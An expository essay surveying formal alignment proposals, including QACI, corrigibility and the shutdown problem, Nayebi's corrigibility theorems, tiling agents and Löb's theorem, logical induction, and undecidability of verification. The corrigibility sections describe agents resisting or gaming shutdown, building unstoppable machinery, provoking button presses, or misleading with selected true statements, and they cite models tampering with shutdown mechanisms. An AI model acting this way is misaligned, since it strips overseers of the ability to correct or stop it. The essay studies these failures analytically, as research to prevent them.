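In June 2004, Yudkowsky corrected a reader who thought the AI would use the extrapolated wishes as data. He described the AI as a process that "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". Such an AI has a reason to correct a wrong estimate of people's wishes, because its real goal is the thing it is estimating. Yudkowsky later mentioned this kind of error detection in his answer to Karnofsky. This error detection doesn't help if the definition of *E* is wrong, since the AI would have no reason to correct the definition.

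The two main problems LessWrong lists with the proposal are that human values may not converge and that the program is extremely hard to write. For someone with ordinary programming skills, the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Yudkowsky considered the text obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, because in it he had mixed up the process that should start a Friendly AI with a description of a nice place to live.

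### QACI

Orthogonal, a European non-profit, tried to write an indirect goal entirely in mathematics. When Orthogonal announced its founding, it called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) its main agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". The idea is to define good actions as the ones a particular person would recommend, given the chance to think for a very long time. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics, which works roughly like this:

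1. A person saves a computer file containing a question, and later saves another file containing an answer.
2. The formula considers all possible computable universes, with more weight on the simpler ones, and looks for the question file in each. It uses pairs of programs. One program separates the file from everything else in the universe, and the other puts them back together.
3. The formula replaces the question with a different one of the same length.
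4. It follows the altered universe forward to find the answer that the person would have written.
5. The new question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The formula reads the answer as mathematics that gives each possible action a score.

The person doesn't have to work out all of ethics in one sitting, because the answer can be a formula that contains further questions. Each imagined interval can then build on earlier ones. The scheme uses files because a string of bits is much easier to define than a diamond or a happy person.

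Leaving out many details, the score of an action *a* is

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_{h} w(h) \sum_{r} P_h(r \mid q^*)\, S_r(a)$$

Each hypothesis *h* describes a universe and where the files are in it, and *w*(*h*) is its weight. *P*<sub>h</sub>(*r* | *q*\*) is the probability that the person would give answer *r* to the new question *q*\*, and *S*<sub>r</sub>(*a*) is the score of action *a* under that answer. The AI looks for an action with a high total.

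The weights can determine which action wins. Suppose one hypothesis identifies the real person, whose answer scores action A at 0.8 and action B at 0.2. Another identifies a copy of the file planted by an attacker, where the answer scores A at 0 and B at 1. If the real person has 90 percent of the weight, A wins by 0.72 to 0.28. If the planted copy has more than 37.5 percent, B wins.

Leake and Persson try to keep attackers out by preferring files that are close in time to the expected one. They also attach to each answer a signature that the AI must be unable to compute, for example because it requires a quantum computer and the AI runs on an ordinary one. They assume both a suitable signature function and an AI that tries to find high-scoring actions. QACI is therefore a candidate for the statement of a theorem, but nobody has proved that the person's answer would be good or that any AI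 would pursue it.

### Pointing at values without computing them

*The formal goal is a pointer* responds to the objection that no machine can search all possible universes. It argues that the goal only has to identify human values, and that the AI can work out the rest. A commenter compared this to the phrase "the contents of the box I see in front of me", which picks out the contents exactly even if the speaker doesn't know what they are. An AI pursuing QACI would treat the score as an unknown quantity and estimate it. If it understood people well, it might realize that the formula mostly amounts to human values, and act on them without computing the formula.

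This answers the objection about computing well, but everything now depends on what the formula points at. The post's author concedes that if it points at the wrong thing, the AI will maximize something else. One commenter asked what would happen if the person in the formula were someone like Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. The author was 60 percent confident that nearly everyone would arrive at almost the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory, which leaves a 40 percent chance that the choice of person matters enormously.

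The commenter wasn't comfortable with an AI maximizing even the commenter's own extrapolated values, since people may want different things once they control the universe. The commenter preferred to point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust, and also worried that an AI might make a catastrophic mistake while it was still too weak to understand the goal. The author hoped to adapt a do-no-harm principle to prevent this, but had not worked out how.

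### Corrigibility as a smaller theorem

Developers might not need to give an AI a perfect goal if they could correct the AI after discovering a mistake. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. An AI usually has a reason to resist both, because it can't achieve its current goal if someone switches it off or changes that goal. Some current models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task, according to research discussed in *ShutdownMod* (2026).

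Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a MIRI paper, listed five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
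- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, people press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the agent's normal utility function and *U*<sub>S</sub> one that rewards shutting down. The simplest design uses *U*<sub>S</sub> if people press the button and *U*<sub>N</sub> if they don't, but then the agent will prefer one case to the other. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent expects 6, so it would disable the button even if doing so lowered its utility by 1, because it would still get 9. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent expects 15 and can get 20 by provoking people into pressing the button.

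The paper's main proposal, a variation on an idea by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, makes the agent indifferent. If someone presses the button, the agent receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press},\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press},\, a]$$

The correction makes both cases equally good in expectation. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button. They also proved that it chooses its first action exactly as a normal agent would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. The agent therefore meets the first condition and, on a generous reading, the last, but it has problems with the other three.

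Suppose an agent writes software for heavy machinery. It could make the machinery stop on command by giving up 0.1 units out of 100. Without this feature, a shutdown might be a disaster, but the correction compensates the agent for it. The agent therefore keeps the 0.1 units and builds machinery that nobody can stop.

The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. It counts only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. An agent that couldn't reach its button might even commit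 to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all five conditions. They thought treating hypothetical events differently might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder, because making sure other agents obey shutdown commands takes effort away from the normal goal. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent constructing a building, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

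Later researchers proved more under narrower assumptions or changed the conditions. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer and proved that it works in a large set of universes without forces hostile enough to break it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, because people may want an agent to encourage one when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

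*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI whose goal is to be shut down. As soon as it can escape from an inner sandbox, it presses its own shutdown button, which warns people before it can do real harm. The paper states an informal theorem that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI. The theorem assumes that the ability to escape comes before every dangerous ability, that abilities don't jump suddenly, that the AI really does pursue shutdown, and that people won't carry on despite the warning. No proof about an AI can establish that last assumption. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still described an agent stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

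### What Nayebi proves

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an agent five scores instead of a single reward. From most to least important, they measure whether the agent waits for human approval, keeps the off-switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task well. The agent adds them up, with weights far enough apart that doing the task well cannot make up for failing to wait for approval.

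For example, suppose the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 20 points. The other four scores can change the total by at most 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18 points. The agent therefore waits for approval, however much acting would raise the task score.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best strategy for such an agent is to wait, preserve the switch, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and only then to do the task well. A second theorem allows for errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, and proves that the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the combined error. With the weights above and the most favorable value for the remaining constant, a combined error of 0.01 leads to violations in at most about 1.5 percent of cases.

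However, the error bound has to hold for every possible history. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error. Machine learning usually produces evidence about average error on the data developers have. A score that is accurate almost everywhere could still be badly wrong in one rare situation, and the theorem would then guarantee very little.

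The theorem for many rounds can apply only to agents that discount the future heavily. Its discount factor γ is how much the agent values the next round compared with the present one. Each safety margin in the weights must exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is the sum of the weights if the task score stays between −1 and 1. One of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight, while *B* is more than four times the fourth weight, because the first three weights are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that makes long plans needs a γ close to 1. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps between the weights as γ rises, but this also enlarges *B*, so it cannot satisfy the condition as stated.

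Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. To rule this out in the one-round game, he assumes that a vigilant human switches the agent off whenever the available information suggests that continuing would be worse. He also assumes that shutting down is not harmful on average. For the many-round version, he adds the assumption that every new agent inherits the same five scores. He proves that if an attacker can alter the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the agent will stay corrigible.

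Soares and colleagues had warned against simply adding penalties for deception, because an agent that still benefits from deceiving people will look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. Nayebi's weights stop the agent from giving up truthfulness to do better at its task, but they don't remove this problem, because his definition of truthfulness only requires each sentence to be true. An agent could still mislead people by carefully selecting true sentences. The theorem covers less than one about human values would, but people still have to define approval, truth and reversibility correctly.

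### Contested values and groups of AIs

All of these definitions require someone to decide what the AI should aim at. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that the usual definition of alignment, acting in accordance with human intentions or values, doesn't specify whose values count. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, found that researchers have paid too little attention to this question and to what human values are.

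In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values don't define a single, fixed target. People disagree, and combining clear preferences can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Großmann cites related impossibility results to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand.

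The target also changes over time, and AI may help change it. An AI that aims for people's approval could succeed by changing what they approve of, a problem Großmann calls performative target shift. Developers could fix the target at today's values, but then they would preserve today's moral mistakes. QACI avoids some of this influence because its question file dates from before the AI starts running, but this means relying heavily on one person.

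Großmann discusses a reply by Gabriel and Keeling, who propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That could still be progress, since people who disagree about policy often accept the same voting rules. But the proof-checked strategy would require a mathematical definition of the process.

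His other argument is that aligned AIs can form a harmful group, even if everyone agrees on a target and each AI meets it. An AI that helps one citizen send a comment to a government agency does nothing wrong, but millions of such comments could overwhelm the agency. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Groups of agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that neither this study nor the others he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so some of the fault may lie with them.

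An advocate of proof could reply that a fully aligned AI would notice the overwhelmed agency and stop sending comments. This is convincing when one AI can foresee the harm and prevent it, but sometimes the right action depends on what other AIs are about to do. Suppose two AIs both want exactly one of them to respond to an emergency, and they can't communicate. If each responds with probability one half, half the time both respond or neither does, even though their goals are identical and good. To rule out such failures, a theorem would have to cover the whole group, including AIs whose developers had proved nothing about them.

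## Proving that goals survive self-modification

A proof about a program covers only that program. If a hospital updates the software in its drug pump, the old theorem is still true, but the pump no longer runs the code that the theorem describes. The same problem arises each time an AGI rewrites itself or builds another AI. The proof-checked strategy therefore needs an AI that adopts a new program only after proving that the program will keep the same goals. A ban on self-modification would not remove this need, because the AI could still write a more capable program on another computer.

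In the discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky expected 10 percent of the effort to go into getting the rule for the AI's goals right, and 90 percent into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working throughout self-improvement. He considered goals more fragile than beliefs, because "with beliefs, reality bites back". An AI that came to believe things fall upward would make bad predictions, which its healthy parts could notice. But if an accident changed a tenth of its utility function, no observation would reveal the error.

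Two other participants had doubts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that an AI might have to infer its goals from evidence, much as it infers facts, so a fault that spoiled its inference about goals could spoil its beliefs too. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that an AI's safety may be correlated with whether it works at all. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

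### Gödel machines

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. It starts with two programs. One deals with the environment, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

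$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

where *u* is expected utility. When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

A Gödel machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching for a better rewrite. Suppose the machine earns 10 units a day and has 100 days left. It has found a rewrite that would delete the proof searcher but raise earnings to 12 units a day, for a total of 1,200. If the axioms imply that ten more days of searching would produce a program earning 15 units a day, waiting is worth 10 × 10 + 90 × 15 = 1,450, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber's main theorem generalizes this result: if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it beats waiting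 for any other rewrite the search might find later. The axioms also have to be true, since consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly.

The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the old one. This is a mathematical form of Yudkowsky's point about the pill that would make him enjoy murder. The theorem holds equally for a terrible utility function. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, and says it may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

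A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. Schmidhuber thought this limit shouldn't worry anyone, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either." But people often adopt improvements because they tried them and they worked, without proving anything.

The optimality theorem describes what happens once the machine has found a proof, but doesn't show that it will ever find one. According to Schmidhuber, a proof that a rewrite is useful also covers all the later rewrites it leads to. But to find such a proof, the machine has to show that its next version, which will also act on proofs, will act well.

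### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent is one that approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to build one fails, and they called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

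*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a compact version of the argument. Its agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester may propose another action along with a proof, in some mathematical theory T, that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it isn't. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because a bad proposal won't come with a valid proof.

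Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements has good reason to trust this agent. The trouble starts when the agent considers building a child with the same design. Write Safe(*b*) for the statement that action *b* is at least as good as the fallback, and □φ for the statement that T proves φ. T can express □φ because a proof is a string of symbols, and numbers can encode strings. The parent reasons as follows:

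1. The child will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe. The parent can prove this by reading the child's code. In symbols, if the child does *b*, then □Safe(*b*).
2. The parent needs to prove something slightly different, which is that if the child does *b*, then Safe(*b*).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*). In words, if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

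A child worth building will think of actions that its parent hasn't considered. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle: an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Because the parent doesn't know what the child will do, it can't check the child's proof instead of proving the third step. It has to establish that step in advance for every action the child might take.

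The third step seems too obvious to cause difficulty. The parent already acts on proofs in T, so it already behaves as if they were reliable. But T itself can't prove the step, except where it is useless, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem holds for every theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Such a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

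Suppose the developers add the missing trust as an axiom, so that T contains □φ → φ for every statement φ. Taking φ to be "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies that T now proves 0 = 1, and every other statement follows from this contradiction. T proves that preserving the AI's goals is safe and also that erasing them is safe. The agent would accept any proposal, because T would prove that each one is safe.

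### Löb's theorem, step by step

The proof uses three facts about what T can prove:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T is strong enough to check a proof that somebody gives it.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. Anyone who has proofs of "if φ, then ψ" and of φ can join them into a proof of ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, but now T itself proves it.

The proof also needs a self-referring sentence, L, which amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel found a way to write such sentences in arithmetic. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.

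Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. The rest takes eight steps:

1. From the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. By the first fact, T proves □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. Using the second fact twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. Combining this with step 3, T proves □L → □φ.
5. By the assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 4, T proves □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
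7. By the first fact, T proves □L.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves φ.

These steps don't depend on what φ means, so if φ is "the child is safe", T proves that the child is safe without using any facts about the child. A version of the theorem also holds for agents with limited time and memory, so the obstacle remains on real computers.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't use this argument to approve even a child with exactly the same code and goals. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving its own code unchanged is also a choice of successor, and the agent has just as much trouble justifying that. This is a more serious problem than some critics have taken the obstacle to be. In their view, certain safe rewrites have no proof of safety, which would be tolerable because an AI could choose among the many rewrites that do have one.

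When such an agent can't prove that a rewrite is safe, it takes its fallback action, so the obstacle doesn't make it dangerous. The risk is that developers who want a more useful agent will make it trust itself more than it should.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with excess trust using an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or leave it for the next day, when it will face the same choice with the same code. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. The goal is met either way, so the agent does nothing today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

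An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this reasoning because it can't assume that tomorrow's proof will be correct, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. An agent must trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it leaves everything to them.

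### Successors with different theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest way around the obstacle gives each child a weaker theory than its parent. The sequence of theories starts with T₀, which is ZFC. T₁ adds axioms stating that if T₀ proves a statement, that statement is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because no theory in the sequence has such axioms about itself. All of these theories are consistent if a standard assumption slightly stronger than ZFC is true.

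An agent that uses T₇ can approve a child that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another. Developers could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ to get the million rewrites in Yudkowsky's example, but they would have to choose the number in advance. Each generation would also lose some of its parent's axioms and so be able to prove less, whereas an AI that improves itself ought to become better at mathematics.

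There is also an infinite sequence of theories that lets an agent rewrite itself indefinitely. Every theory in the sequence proves only true statements, and each proves that the next can be trusted on statements that would fail at some definite time if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" is one of these, at least if a computer could simulate the world, because if the statement is false there is a first moment at which the AI destroys it. "Somebody eventually presses the button" is not, because however long the button has gone unpressed, someone may still press it later. The agent therefore can't use this kind of trust to justify procrastinating.

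The restriction is less limiting than it may seem. Suppose an agent receives at most one unit of reward per day and weights the days 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If plan A earns nothing in the first three days, it can earn at most 1/8 after that. If plan B earns the full reward on the first day, it already has 1/2. Three days are therefore enough to refute the claim that A is at least as good as B. Fallenstein and Soares show that with weights like these, the agent can compare an action with the fallback using a statement of the permitted form. This is the most encouraging of the proof-based results, although it covers only agents that give less and less weight to the distant future.

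### Probabilistic reflection

Löb's theorem concerns statements that a theory proves outright. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz explored this possibility the same year in *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic*. They looked for a way to assign a probability P to every mathematical statement, including statements about P itself, that satisfies a rule called the reflection principle:

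$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

If the probability the system assigns to φ lies strictly between two rational numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system therefore has arbitrarily precise, but not exact, information about its own probabilities.

That last gap prevents a contradiction. Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) is less than 1/2 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.6, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Only P(G) = 1/2 avoids a contradiction. The system is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 1/2, but it remains unsure whether P(G) is slightly below 1/2.

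Christiano and his colleagues proved that a suitable P exists, but no computer can calculate it. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. The paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, and assigning a probability close enough to 1 is sufficient trust.

### Logical induction

A real AI also has to deal with mathematical questions it hasn't had time to answer. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for doing this well, called logical induction. They imagined a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so the share's price is a probability. Each day, traders buy and sell according to rules that a computer can calculate quickly.

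The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the statements are "the millionth digit of π is 7", "the ten-millionth digit of π is 7" and so on, and about a tenth of them are true, with no pattern that a quick program could find. If the shares kept selling for 5 cents, a trader who bought one of each would make an average of about 5 cents per share, and the total profit would grow without limit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore settle near 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

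Garrabrant and his colleagues described an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many other properties follow from the criterion. The algorithm's probabilities converge. If a quick program can list a series of provable statements, the algorithm learns to give them high probabilities even when the proofs would take far longer to find. It also learns roughly what its own probabilities are, and it comes to trust its future judgment. For example, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90 percent now. The Löbian obstacle prevents a proof-based agent from trusting itself in this way.

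These guarantees describe the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain why it also isn't enough to build the kind of agent they want. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to correct them, so an agent that used them to make commitments could commit to almost anything. The agent also has to consider every state of belief it might find itself in. But at any moment the algorithm has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any statement that has one. The agent therefore has no probabilities for the statements that describe its possible states of belief. Abram Demski, the MIRI researcher who argued with Shah in 2019, had worked on a version with Martín Soto, but they did not obtain a tiling theorem.

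### Agents with no reason to change

Demski and his co-authors approach tiling through decisions instead of proofs. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other when given the chance. The same definition applies to an AI and its later self, to people deciding whether to rely on an AI, and to a corrigible AI that leaves people free to switch it off.

Some agents have a reason to change themselves even if their goals are stable. In one example, a being that can predict an agent's choices flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). Under most standard decision theories, an agent that has seen heads should not pay, because it would only lose the money. An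 agent that follows one of these theories would therefore rewrite itself before the flip, if it could, so that it would pay.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict by having an agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its behavior and not on how it thinks. Under that condition, whatever the agent could achieve by modifying itself, it could also achieve by choosing to behave as the modified agent would.

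They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. In another version of the theory, the agent makes one decision at a time and can fail to trust its other decisions. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, without remembering the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. The agent presses red, although it would do better by forcing itself to press green both times.

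Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem for this version too, but only by assuming that such conflicts don't occur. They also assume that each modification changes only one of the agent's responses and can't lead to further modifications, which excludes the long chains of rewrites that worried Yudkowsky. They further assume that the agent can estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

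Their theorems also allow an agent to be indifferent about modifying itself, and an indifferent agent might let its goals change. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and write that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice.

### The distance from a working AI

None of these theorems is about an AI that anyone has built. Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory, which it never has to calculate. For a real AI, somebody would have to write that definition, including both the AI's goals and a description of the world. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic isn't a realistic way to reason about the physical environment. They defend the model because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expect similar problems in systems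 that don't use proofs. The procrastination paradox in Christiano's probabilistic system supports that expectation.

In a transcript published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he hoped to prove things about how an AI reasons. He thought first-order logic, the usual language of formal proofs, was a bad fit for describing the AI's environment. A theorem might establish, for instance, that the AI expects its reasoning under uncertainty to improve, and that rewriting itself doesn't add a new, independent chance of error each time. He had no such theorem and said only that one might be possible.

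By 2015, MIRI considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. It justified the research as a source of insights that might carry over to more realistic designs. One such insight, relevant to anyone planning to build a Gödel machine or something like it, is that adding an axiom of self-trust seems sensible but ruins the system. But the proof-checked strategy requires a proof that an AI will keep its goals, and insights like this don't provide one.

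Developers might avoid some of the difficulty by building an AI that can't alter its basic learning algorithm, however capable the rest of it becomes. They would then have less to prove about rewrites, but they would still have to prove that the AI can't get around the restriction by building another AI without it.

### Whether the problem can wait

Christiano, who had helped develop the probabilistic approach, came to doubt that the problem needed special attention. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an AI that shares people's values and can estimate any quantity as well as they can. Such an AI can also estimate the value of building a successor, and its estimate will account for the benefit of shared goals and any risk in the design. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and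 that if they don't, they can probably leave it to the AI.

He notes that people have no axiom of self-trust. They trust their own judgment as far as experience supports it, and they treat a wise colleague's opinion as strong evidence, though further facts can overturn it. An AI could treat its successor's conclusions the same way. This would avoid the Löbian obstacle, because the AI would never assume that everything its successor proves is true.

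Christiano assumes that the AI already shares people's values, but developers who hand the problem to a human-level AI are trusting a system that they haven't yet shown to be safe. If its goals are slightly wrong, its skill at reasoning will help it preserve them. This is a serious objection to delegation, but it doesn't show that tiling theorems would help, because a theorem about stability would also help the AI preserve the wrong goals. Prior theory is most useful in the narrower case where the first AI has good goals and can design powerful successors but isn't yet good at judging whether they share those goals.

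Whether an AI's goals survive self-modification depends partly on how many changes it makes. One defender of MIRI's work imagined a human mind running as software and trying to modify itself a billion times. The defender expected the mind either to end up with very different values or to stop early because it couldn't be confident enough in each change. Formally verified proofs were the only way the defender knew for a human to gain enough confidence in most of the changes.

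Christiano thinks the number of changes that matter is closer to ten. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then its ability to design AIs has made the earlier work obsolete. Developers can test small changes in batches, and the old version can monitor the new one. If each of ten steps has a 1 percent chance of ruining the goals, the goals survive with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. At 0.1 percent per step, the probability is about 99 percent. Ordinary engineering might reach such error rates, but a billion independent changes would need error rates that only something like proof could provide.

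Christiano's estimate depends on how ruinous errors arise. He expects very few bugs to change an AI's goals while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and he thinks it would be hard for a new version to hide such a change from the old one. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of error because a changed goal doesn't cause bad predictions that would reveal it. Christiano's argument is stronger for errors in the AI's methods of reasoning, which experience can correct. But a faulty method of approving successors could change the AI's goals before experience corrected the method.

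Christiano's argument concerns what is likely to make AI safe, which may be enough for someone who accepts a 1 percent risk. It can't meet the standard of the proof-checked strategy, which would require developers who planned to let an AI solve the problem to prove first that it would solve it correctly. They would again need a way to prove in advance that a smarter reasoner's conclusions will be right.

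## Undecidability and the limits of verification

Some critics hold that nobody can verify an AI's alignment, even in principle. They rely on theorems from the 1930s and 1950s about what one program can determine about another. Those theorems are correct and have short proofs, so the dispute is about whether they apply to the proof-checked strategy.

### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly for every input. Alan Turing found the most famous example in 1936: will a given program, run on a given input, ever stop? Suppose someone has written a program, `halts(p, x)`, that always answers this correctly for program p and input x. Anyone could then use it to write another program:

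```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to alignment in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They imagine an AI that contains a copy of whatever program is meant to verify it. The AI runs this verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned", so either verdict is wrong.

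### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, connect halting to safety in another way. Take any program T and any input x, and add a routine that harms people:

```
combined():
    run T on x
    harm people
```

The combined program first runs T on x, which harms nobody because T has no access to the world outside the computer. It starts the harmful routine only if T stops. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm-checker, a program that reads any other program and correctly reports whether it would harm people. They could find out whether T stops on x by giving the combined program to the checker, without ever running it. "Harmful" would mean that T stops, and "harmless" would mean that it runs forever. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it can't exist.

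In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. According to the Alignment Forum's article *Rice's Theorem*, no general procedure can determine whether the function a program computes has a given nontrivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

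The construction also works for full alignment if a fully aligned AI replaces the harmful routine. The combined program first runs T, then behaves as that AI would. If T never stops, the AI never starts, and the program does nothing to pursue what people want. The combined program is therefore aligned exactly when T stops.

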